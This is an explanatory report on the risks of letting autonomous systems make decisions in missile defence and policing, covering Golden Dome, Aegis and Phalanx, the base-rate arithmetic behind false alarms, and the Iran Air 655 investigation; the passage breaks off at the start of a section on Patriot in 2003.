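# Risks of delegating missile defence and law enforcement to autonomous AI systems

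## Which decisions could be handed over, and how many already are

Delegating missile defence or law enforcement to autonomous AI systems means letting software or robots fire on an incoming missile, or stop, arrest or use force against a person, without anyone approving that particular action. Missile defence consists of the sensors, command software and interceptors that find and destroy missiles in flight. An interceptor is a missile or other weapon fired to destroy an incoming missile or aircraft. Law enforcement covers police powers over the public, from asking for a name to shooting someone.

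As far as public evidence shows, no state has handed missile defence or law enforcement over to autonomous systems completely, but parts of both already run without human intervention. Warships have carried guns that find and shoot at missiles by themselves since about 1980. The United States is building a national missile shield that one of its generals wants to make decisions in milliseconds, and a sheriff's office in Florida has tried out a self-driving patrol car. Critics fear that machines with this authority will shoot down friendly aircraft, seize the wrong people or start a war, and that nobody will be held responsible. Supporters reply that some attacks arrive too fast for people to handle. Which side is right depends a good deal on the decision being delegated.

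### Two chains of decision

Defending against a missile attack takes six steps. Sensors detect the launch, usually when an early-warning satellite picks up the heat of the engines. Radars and satellites track the object to determine its speed, course and rough point of impact. A person or computer then identifies the object, which could be a warhead, a decoy, debris or an airliner. A commander or computer assigns an interceptor, fires it, and assesses whether it hit. If it missed and there is still time, the defender assigns another.

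Defences often fail before the decision to fire, although public argument tends to focus on the firing itself. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes two American cases. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Staff at the base detected them but could not work out their intent, and nobody there had the authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US post in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Firing faster would not have helped in either case. Better identification might have saved the soldiers at Tower 22, which is a fair argument for automation.

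Policing has its own sequence of decisions. Something flags a person, vehicle or place as suspicious, and an officer or a program identifies who is there. Police then stop the person and may arrest them or use force, and an official charges or penalises them. A speed camera skips the stop and the arrest. It flags the car, reads the plate and starts a penalty notice, although in many jurisdictions an official reviews the case before the notice goes out.

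Speed is a much weaker reason to delegate decisions to AI in policing than in missile defence, except in the few seconds around the use of force. Missile defenders have minutes or seconds to act, and their target usually has nobody inside. Police act on people who have rights and can explain themselves, and a case may run for weeks, with several points at which somebody could notice a mistake.

### In, on and out of the loop

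Soldiers and engineers describe a person's place in such a chain as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

Changing a setting can move the same weapon between these arrangements. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted air defence system, has a semi-automatic mode in which the operator approves each launch. In its automatic mode, the battery launches at whatever its software classes as a threat unless the operator intervenes. (Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.) Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, relies more on rules that the crew writes. Officers enter conditions such as speed, altitude and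 heading, and choose how much the computer may do on its own against detected objects that meet them. At the most automatic setting, the ship fires on those objects, and the crew can intervene only by breaking off the engagement.

The system that goes furthest is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that ships carry against missiles that have got past their other defences. Once the crew switches it to automatic, every step from detection to assessment runs inside the gun mount. The crew can still order it to cease fire, which formally puts them on the loop, but an engagement lasts only a few seconds, so they are probably out of the loop for any single burst. A wiring diagram therefore can't show whether a person could stop a machine in time.

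Older systems like these show that militaries will let machines fire under some conditions. The gun protects one ship, in a small volume of sky, against fast objects heading straight for it, and the captain switches it on only after deciding that the danger justifies it. A missile shield over a continent has none of these limits built in.

Some automatic actions draw hardly any objection. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without a human in the chain. The Israelis wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Objections are also few because a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

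Police use machines for the early steps in deciding whether to act against someone. Facial recognition software compares a face from a photograph or video with a stored collection and returns likely matches, and an investigator decides what to do with them. Some British forces use it on live video to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers on the street decide whether to stop anyone it flags. Wrong matches have led officers to arrest the wrong people. Patrol robots record video as they move around car parks or stations. Police drones can hold position and fly a route by themselves, but a remote pilot usually decides where they go and what they film.

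Cardona reports in *When the patrol car drives itself* that Miami-Dade's self-driving patrol car, which the sheriff's office calls the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, began a 12-month pilot in October 2025. It has all-round cameras, thermal imaging and a drone that it can launch. The car drives in traffic without anyone approving each move, but it does little police work of its own beyond watching, transmitting and being visible. Deputies keep the powers to stop and arrest.

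### Advice, supervised action and authority

Delegating to a machine means giving it authority, which is standing permission to take some kind of action without a person approving each instance. People often confuse having authority with advising or acting under supervision. A facial recognition program advises. The Patriot missile defence system in automatic mode acts under an operator's supervision, but it also has authority over launches that fit its criteria. It has no authority to decide that the country is at war or that the battery should be in automatic mode.

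The technical capability to automate a decision is separate from the authority to do so. A police department could set up a facial recognition system so that a match automatically triggers an arrest warrant, but somebody would have to grant the system that authority.

Restricting AI to an advisory role may not make it safe. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported on a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, since the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the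 debate should look beyond a system's degree of autonomy to whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a given environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

A label such as "in the loop" describes a person's place in the decision process, but it takes other evidence to find out how much that person controls. An officer with five seconds to decide and a single recommendation on the screen is in the loop and may control very little. A captain who switches on a Phalanx with a clear idea of what it will shoot at has less say over each burst, but perhaps more over the outcome.

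Firms in the business expect people to have less direct control over these systems. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One (2025) that AI-enabled fire control moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, where people supervise and can still act faster than now. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, went further at a conference in September 2026. He said that humans begin in the loop and that the work should lead to a system where they start the loop and end up outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Both men work for companies that stand to sell such systems, so their remarks are better evidence of where industry is heading than of what any military has agreed to.

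### Firing an interceptor and ordering retaliation

In the United States, only the president can order nuclear retaliation, but commanders can fire interceptors under rules set beforehand. Mistaken retaliation would also do far more harm. Firing an interceptor at a false alarm wastes an expensive missile and at worst destroys an aircraft full of people, while retaliating for an attack that never happened could kill millions and would invite a real attack. Someone could therefore sensibly accept automatic interceptors and refuse automatic retaliation.

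Still, the two are connected because both depend on early warning. An error in the satellites and radars they share could reach an interceptor battery and a president within the same few minutes. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* notes that the executive order behind the planned US shield also requires it to guarantee the country's second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. If the shield did that well, it might ease the pressure on a president to retaliate at once.

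Missile defence can also include "left of launch" action, which means acting against a missile before it leaves the ground. The general in charge of the US missile shield listed it among his tools before the Senate in April 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that assurances about humans in the nuclear loop overlook this area, where the US military is bringing AI into systems for predicting and preventing launches. The article is a critical magazine piece and does not show that any machine has authority over such a strike. Attacking another country's missiles on the strength of a forecast is an offensive act, even if a missile defence programme pays for it. The usual argument for automatic interceptors, that they only hit things already on their way, therefore does not apply.

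### Golden Dome in late 2026

The question of delegation is most pressing for that shield, Golden Dome. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 as a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Assistant Secretary Marc Berkowitz described the existing homeland defence as a single layer of ground-based interceptors, designed to stop a small North Korean attack, with no defence against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles.

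General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, described two stages in a speech on 17 September 2026. The first, due by 2028, is to connect weapons that the military mostly owns already to defend against a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons such as lasers, along with new sensors, communications and quantum technology. He calls the stages Epic 1 and Epic 2, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could consist of the interceptors now in Alaska, Patriot and similar batteries, and extra protection for Washington and for Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. If so, the main change by 2028 would be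 the software that connects the weapons.

Of the new weapons, space-based interceptors leave the least room for human decisions. The Space Force wants a constellation of them in low Earth orbit that can hit missiles in several phases of flight, including the first minutes, while the engines burn (the boost phase). La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and a plan to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. All 12 firms have passed ground tests, the first of four milestones, and flight tests start in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

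Each such interceptor gets one shot, and only if its orbit brings it within range while the missile is still burning. In a large attack, as Gopalaswamy and Dant explain, hundreds of launches would each be within reach of several interceptors. Something must decide which interceptor takes which missile, which missiles to leave for later layers, and which apparent launches are decoys or debris. Both authors, who think Golden Dome is the right programme, conclude that a human would not have time to decide on each shot.

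The command software is meant to make those assignments. Guetlein told the senators that he would network the country's sensors and weapons, automate them, and use AI to get a better fire-control solution, which is the calculation of which weapon to fire, when, and at what point in the sky. He called the software a "glue layer" that links older command systems machine to machine. Defense Daily quoted an Army general who described the aim as "any sensor, best shooter", which would let a radar in one state guide an interceptor in another. A consortium of companies is writing the software. Guetlein put the number of companies at 11 in April, while DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) put it at nine in August. DefenseScoop also reported that the first large tests were meant to validate this software and new links between sensors and weapons.

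Officials have been fairly open about wanting fewer human decisions in missile defence. In a release from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Major General Mark Piper of the North American air defence command said that the defence must get beyond systems "operating at human speed" and "make decisions in milliseconds". Taken literally, this rules out a human in the loop, because no person can approve anything that fast, though he may have been thinking more of sorting and tracking than of firing.

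Guetlein gave the most specific statement on 14 September 2026. He said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". The exact wording deserves some caution, because the fullest published version is in Gopalaswamy and Dant's article, which quotes only those fragments, six weeks later. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*, a direct report of his conference remarks that day, leaves the passage out. Saying that control "can be" fully human is also weaker than promising that it will be.

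Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the programme's first mission. Full human control applies in peacetime, which is sensible because the shield then has almost nothing to shoot at and an alarm is most likely to be false. But a surprise attack on the country's leaders would also begin in peacetime. Either the system's setting would have to change within minutes of the first detection, based on the same sensor data that a person would want to check, or people would have to approve shots under extreme time pressure. In the quoted remarks, Guetlein does not say which would happen, or who would change the setting.

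Golden Dome's future may depend first on funding. Guetlein estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully meets the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In August he warned that work could stop in October without new funds, as Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026) reported. In November the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee still said that the programme might not get enough money, according to El Cronista.

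### The slow spread of police robots

Cardona, a police captain, writes that autonomous patrol vehicles will eventually arrive in communities and that only the timing is in question. The growth of driverless taxis supports the driving part of her forecast. By May 2025 they were carrying passengers four million miles a month in California, eight times the figure of a year earlier.

Robots have been used much less for police and security work. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cited a count by the news organisation Proof News of at least 21 security robot systems deployed across the United States in the past decade. That is about two a year in a country with some 18,000 police agencies, and the broadcast described the robots' use as already in decline. New York police, for example, put a Knightscope K5, a rolling tower of cameras, in the Times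 Square subway station in September 2023, with officers to accompany it, and had withdrawn it by February 2024.

Cardona herself lists cybersecurity, continuing costs and public suspicion of constant monitoring among the obstacles. Another may be that a fixed camera is cheaper than a robot that can only watch. But a police department can buy facial recognition software without deploying a robot, so a poor market for rolling robots is weak evidence that police will keep making other decisions themselves.

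### Why the evidence is indirect

No missile shield or police force has been fully delegated to AI, so there are no failures to count. Guetlein told the September conference that his office deliberately keeps the architecture of Golden Dome, the closest project to such a shield, from the public so as not to warn adversaries. No large missile attack on the United States has ever tested a defence of it, and police robots have watched people without holding power over them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They calculate how long a decision can take and how often an alarm would be false, read the investigations of accidents with partly automatic weapons, run experiments on people who supervise machines, put current AI models into simulated crises, and study what policing software has done so far. Lawyers, philosophers and historians study what a machine may do and what people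 have done when they refused an order. Accident reports, for instance, cover the days when something went wrong but not the many when an automatic mode worked, and volunteers in a laboratory know that no one will die. Such evidence could mislead in either direction, since a machine built for full authority might do better than today's half-automated ones, or fail in ways that they could not.

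## What calculation shows about speed and false alarms

The best argument for letting a machine decide to fire is that a person would decide too late for firing to work. Simple arithmetic can test this claim, because engineers know roughly how long missiles burn and how quickly sensors respond. Similar arithmetic can roughly estimate how often a fast machine would fire on a false alarm.

### The seconds in a boost-phase intercept

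The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) modelled two North Korean missiles that could reach the United States. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for longer than the newer, solid-fuel Hwasong-18. All times below are measured from launch.

| | Hwasong-18 | Hwasong-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 30 s | 45 s |
| The defence has a fire-control solution | 45 s | 65 s |
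| Latest intercept that protects the whole continental US | 145 s | 260 s |
| Engines burn out | 170 s | 289 s |
| Time left for deciding and flying together | 100 s | 195 s |

The interceptor must hit well before burnout, because a missile that has almost finished its burn can still send its warhead most of the way. Against the Hwasong-18 that leaves 100 seconds, and each second someone spends deciding leaves the interceptor less time to fly.

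A defender can gain decision time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The American Physical Society estimated that a space-based system with no decision time would need at least 1,600 interceptors to be sure of having one within reach of a single Hwasong-18. Allowing 30 seconds to decide raises the number to 3,600. Both figures assume that the system leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended. The number climbs steeply because a delay reduces the distance each interceptor can travel in time, and the area it can cover shrinks with the square of that distance. Against the slower Hwasong-15, the same 30 seconds raises the number only from 400 to 500.

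The physicists priced the 400-interceptor system at $8 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, giving humans 30 seconds to decide about a single Hwasong-18 would cost roughly another $40 billion to $65 billion, though launch prices have since fallen far below those used in the estimate. Whether humans have time to decide therefore depends partly on how much a government will pay.

Wright, a researcher at MIT, drew up a similar time budget in *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) for a missile that burns for 180 seconds. It allows 30 seconds for detection, 15 for tracking, 30 for the decision and 100 for the interceptor's flight, with a hit 5 seconds before burnout. Wright thinks even a machine should not fire at the first opportunity, because the missile moves less than 10 km during tracking, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and a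 solid-fuel missile has burned out its first stage, so the defence knows much better where it is going. An interceptor launched too early needs extra fuel to correct its course and may be wasted on a rocket that threatens nobody. If the machine should wait anyway, a person could use those 30 seconds to look at the data, although that is very little time to form a judgement.

Automating the decision to fire doesn't always make boost-phase defence possible. The American Physical Society found that interceptors on ships or drones off the Korean coast could not protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea, even if they were fired instantly. An attacker could also build missiles that burn out faster. Wright cites US Defense Department studies which found that boosters could burn out in less than a minute, leaving under 15 seconds after the fire-control solution. Speed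 is therefore a reason to automate only when a missile burns long enough for an interceptor to reach it but not long enough for a person to decide first.

The midcourse phase, when the engines have stopped and the warhead coasts through space, allows far more time. It lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a North Korean missile aimed at the continental United States, and existing US interceptors in Alaska and California work in this phase. Engineers can sometimes extend the time available. GovExec (2024) reported that the Missile Defense Agency had changed how these interceptors use their rocket stages, which an official said gained "minutes of additional intercept space, decision space".

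The difficulty in midcourse is telling the warhead from decoys, because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum. Firing early gives sensors less time to tell them apart. Software may well help, but that is a reason to let it advise a person, who would still have time to approve the shot.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

A fast decision helps only if the alarm is real, and that depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of everything the system examines that really is an attack. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that do. Real attacks that set off the alarm then make up *p·h* of all events, while harmless events that set it off make up *(1−p)·f*. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the chance that an alarm is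 real:

P = p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

A hypothetical system examines 10 million events, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are attacks. It catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 harmless events. It therefore catches 99 attacks but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives a medical example in which a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then considered software that looks for two computer break-ins a day among 100,000 events. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, the software could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, even if it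 caught every break-in. At the same false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of break-ins lowered the share of real alarms to 58%. Missing more break-ins made little difference, so the first step towards trustworthy alarms is to reduce the false ones.

The base rate also changes with events. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000 in the invented system, the same alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. This partly supports General Guetlein's idea of automating more as a threat grows, though a surprise attack would come while the assumed base rate was still low.

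### A second sensor and a shared fault

Adding a second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose the invented system gets a second sensor with the same rates, and both report an attack. The first alarm has already raised the chance of a real attack from 1 in 100,000 to 9%. With 9% as the new base rate, the formula gives a chance of about 99.9% after the second alarm. Requiring both alarms means missing a few more attacks, since both sensors detect the same attack only 98% of the time.

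The United States builds its early warning on this principle. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, calls it "dual phenomenology", which means that two different kinds of sensor should detect an attack. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom judge that China probably lacks this safeguard, and they report optimism in China that AI can tell real warnings from false ones.

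The second sensor adds nothing if everything that causes a false alarm in the first also causes one in the second. The chance that a reported attack is real then stays at 9%. Even a small overlap lowers the chance that an attack reported by both sensors is real. If a shared fault causes 1 in 10 of the first sensor's false alarms, and so sets off both sensors, an attack that both report is real only about half the time. If the shared fault causes 1 in 100, the figure is about 91%, still well below the 99.9% for sensors that fail independently.

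A shared fault could lie in the software instead of the sensors. A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, but if one program cleans, combines and classifies their data, an error in that program can make both seem to confirm an attack. This is worth checking in Golden Dome, which is meant to connect many sensors through common software. A human reviewer who sees only the program's conclusion can't check it independently, though one who can telephone a radar station might be able to.

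Firing several interceptors at one target has a similar weakness. If each has a 50% chance of hitting and they fail independently, four give about a 94% chance of at least one hit. But the extra three don't help if a design flaw makes them all miss or if they all follow the same decoy.

### A crowd of 100,000 faces

The same formula applies to police cameras. Suppose that a system scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. It recognises 90% of wanted people and wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of the others. It flags 9 wanted people and about 10 innocent ones, so about 47% of its matches are right. A vendor could truthfully say that the system clears 99.99% of innocent people. If only one person in the crowd were wanted, about 8% of matches would be right.

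Searching for something rarer makes the problem much worse. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* recounts a rough calculation by Schneier that mass surveillance for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real plot it uncovered.

An officer can easily check a false match in a crowd by asking for a name and looking at a document, which is evidence independent of the camera. A second camera running the same software is a weaker check, because a man who resembles someone on the watchlist will probably match there too. He may also match every week, so the system can repeatedly misidentify the same few people even when its average error rate is low.

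### When delegation pays

Knowing that an alarm is probably false does not settle whether to act on it, because some attacks are so destructive that a small chance of one matters. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a way to compare a person with a machine. It weighs how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what the mistakes cost, and how common failures are. Applied to delegation, the same reasoning gives a rule under which delegation pays if:

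q·ΔS·V > (1−q)·r·C

Here *q* is the chance that the threat is real, given by the base-rate formula. *ΔS* is the gain in the chance of success from acting at once instead of waiting for approval, and *V* is the harm that success averts. *r* is the share of false actions that a human reviewer would stop, and *C* is the harm each false action causes. Delegation has no benefit if acting at once does not improve the chance of success. It also adds no harm if the reviewer never stops a false action, so a police force could make the calculation favour delegation by giving its reviewers too little time or information. Improving the review would be an alternative to delegating in that case.

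Rearranging the rule gives the lowest *q* at which delegation is worthwhile. Nearly all the numbers below are invented and show only how the rule behaves. The first three rows measure harm in deaths, and the last in wrongful arrests.

| Case | ΔS | V | r | C | Delegation pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a city | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 7 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Possible airliner near a military base | 0.3 | 50 | 0.8 | 200 | 91% |
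| Foreign space launch | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 64% |
| Arrest on a face match | 0.02 | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 69% |

In the missile case, the American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear explosion over a major US city could kill a million people. An existing ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million, equivalent to 7 deaths if each is valued at $10 million. On these figures, the threshold for firing is about a 7-in-a-million chance that the alarm is real, and a 9% chance is more than ten thousand times that. If the only loss from a false alarm were one interceptor, it would be hard to object to automatic firing.

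A false alarm could use up interceptors needed for a real attack. The United States has 44 silo-based interceptors and would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so about ten false targets would use them all. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the chance that a real missile arrives afterwards. The benefit of firing faster is also limited by the chance that the interceptor works, and the American Physical Society concluded that no US system has yet proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats.

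The result is reversed for the airliner. An alarm from one sensor gives only a 9% chance that the threat is real, far below the 91% needed to fire. Alarms from two independent sensors meet the threshold, but they don't if the sensors share 1 in 10 of their false alarms. If the aircraft might be a nuclear cruise missile heading for a city, so that *V* is a million deaths, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1,900. The rule would then favour an automatic shot at something that is almost certainly an airliner. Because the choice of *V* can justify nearly any shot, a commander should not hide that choice inside the software.

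Boost-phase defences are at particular risk of mistaking a foreign space launch for an attack. In *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the process starts with determining whether a launch is a hostile missile. Satellite launches are routine, while no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, so the base rate of attacks is very low. The table assumes that shooting down a satellite launcher carries a 1% risk of a war that kills 100 million people. It also assumes that a reviewer would usually recognise an announced launch, although a computer could check the same announcement. If midcourse interceptors could still try to stop the missile, less would be lost by waiting. Cutting *ΔS* to 0.1 raises the threshold to 90%.

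In the arrest, the 47% chance from the crowd example is below the 69% needed. *ΔS* is small because the person usually stays within reach while an officer checks. During a shooting, *ΔS* would be larger, but so would *C*, because a mistake could kill someone.

The rule compares only two choices, acting at once and asking a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies a third, waiting before responding to an alarm. Security staff can wait longer than a missile defender, but the same principle applies to a machine that holds its fire until another sensor reports. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models the warnings before Pearl Harbor, the time needed to prepare a response limits the wait.

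### What the numbers leave out

The formulas look more exact than their inputs. Nobody can estimate *p* by counting past nuclear attacks, because there have been none since missiles and warning satellites appeared. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". Testing can narrow down a sensor's false-alarm rate, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that a model may leave out relevant variables. One Soviet warning system registered sunlight passing through clouds as missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). A designer who had not thought of sunlight would have underestimated *f*.

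An enemy can also deliberately change the numbers behind these calculations. Wright describes cheap decoy rockets that a defence could not tell from armed missiles before it had to commit its interceptors. An attacker could also provoke false alarms until operators stopped believing the alarms, a weakness that Axelsson traces to 1948 advice on burglar alarms. Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest that an adversary could learn which signals move Golden Dome towards more automation. If an enemy used such tactics, the false-alarm rate measured in peacetime tests would no longer apply.

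Adding up harms also treats them as interchangeable. A wrongly arrested man still loses his day even if the system caught nine other people, and many would object to killing airline passengers even if it reduced the total harm. Calculation can show how much harm a policy would do under given assumptions, but not who may fairly be made to bear it.

### Two automatic systems facing each other

In the calculations so far, the threat does not depend on what the defender does. But when both sides automate, one system's response can set off the other's alarm.

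Suppose country A's defence mistakes a satellite launch in country B for an attack and fires interceptors from orbit. B's sensors detect rocket motors igniting above its territory. B may not be able to tell what the rockets are for, since interceptors in orbit can also destroy satellites, as the American Physical Society points out. B's system puts its missile forces on alert and starts jamming A's satellites. A's system detects this and counts it as further evidence of the attack it first reported, although A's own interceptors provoked the response. Like alarms from two sensors with a shared fault, A's two alarms are not independent, even though both countries' systems may be following their rules correctly.

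In a simple model, such an exchange grows when each response is larger than the action that provoked it. Let *g* be the ratio of their sizes. A complete round, in which B responds to A and A responds to B, multiplies the original action by *g²*. Five rounds reduce it to about a tenth if *g* is 0.8, but multiply it by about six if *g* is 1.2. Automation does not necessarily increase *g*, but it shortens each round. Five rounds that would take diplomats and officers a day could take machines a few minutes, leaving little chance for anyone to notice the original mistake.

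The model is crude, since real responses come in steps and a government may stop. Machines could also calm a crisis. The article in War on the Rocks suggests that an algorithm might encourage restraint by producing convincing evidence that a nuclear alert is false. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also expects that better automation in early warning could reduce false alarms, and that most nuclear states will be reluctant to automate much further. It makes two exceptions. States may have people and machines work together more closely to catch false alarms, and a state that fears losing its ability to strike back might automate more to deter an attack.

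A missile shield could give an opponent that fear. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that space-based interceptors would be easy to get around and would encourage destabilising responses. Wright describes one such response, in which an attacker uses short-range missiles to destroy interceptor satellites before they pass over its launch sites. The defender would then have to decide whether the loss of a few satellites was the start of a nuclear attack, and an automatic system would have to do so on very little evidence.

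## What investigations of shootdowns and false nuclear warnings found

Nobody can measure in peacetime how often a missile defence system will mistake a friend for an enemy in war, but investigators have reconstructed several cases where this happened. Their reports, and the records of three false nuclear warnings, cover partly automatic systems between 1979 and 2026. They are most useful for establishing what the machine displayed, what the crew believed, and whether anyone had a second source of information and time to use it.

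### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried an early version of the Aegis combat system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's data tapes did not match what the crew remembered.

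The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision. Once the aircraft was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to decide.

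The crew first misidentified the airliner. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner was sending a civil code, but early on an operator picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The military code appeared only once and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had aimed his query at the airfield, and the queried area did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand.

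The crew then got the altitude wrong. The airliner was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. A petty officer had reported several times that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own console showed a steady climb. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the same reading in front of him but, according to Fogarty's file, passed the report on without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject information that doesn't fit.

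The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, getting closer and not answering warnings. Crowe also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and gathered accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

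The crew's main screen did not show speed or altitude, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. Crowe recommended that the displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, and that nobody faced discipline. Crist set out to correct guidance that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

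Crowe's first account of the shootdown was badly wrong. He said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. This is a good reason to distrust the first official account of any shootdown.

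### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

The Vincennes shootdown can seem to support automating the decision to fire, because the ship's sensors correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported that it was diving. A computer using the same altitude data would not have made that error out of fear.

Altitude did not settle whether to fire. Aegis had good data on the aircraft's position and movement, but none that established what it was. An automatic system would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft, and the guidance in force was to assume that anything from Iran was an enemy. The airliner also met the other obvious conditions for firing, since it was flying towards the ship and had not responded to warnings. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. A computer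 applying the same guidance could have fired sooner.

A programmed rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved the airliner. But Crowe noted that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked the ship within the remaining nine miles, so a designer in 1988 might well have left the rule out.

Another crew also made the right decision without handing it to a machine. The crew of the nearby frigate Sides classed the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The two crews judged the aircraft differently at least partly because the Vincennes crew was busy with the gunboats.

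The case does support adding limited automation. A computer could compare the crew's reports with the radar data and sound a warning when they differ. It could even block the launch until somebody resolved the contradiction, but it would have no authority to fire.

Delay has also led to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship never fired on the missiles, and its Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules which, in Crowe's summary, stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Rogers was working under those rules when his ship shot down the airliner a year later.

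### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war believed incorrect information from their systems, which was nearly the opposite of the mistake the crew of the Vincennes made.

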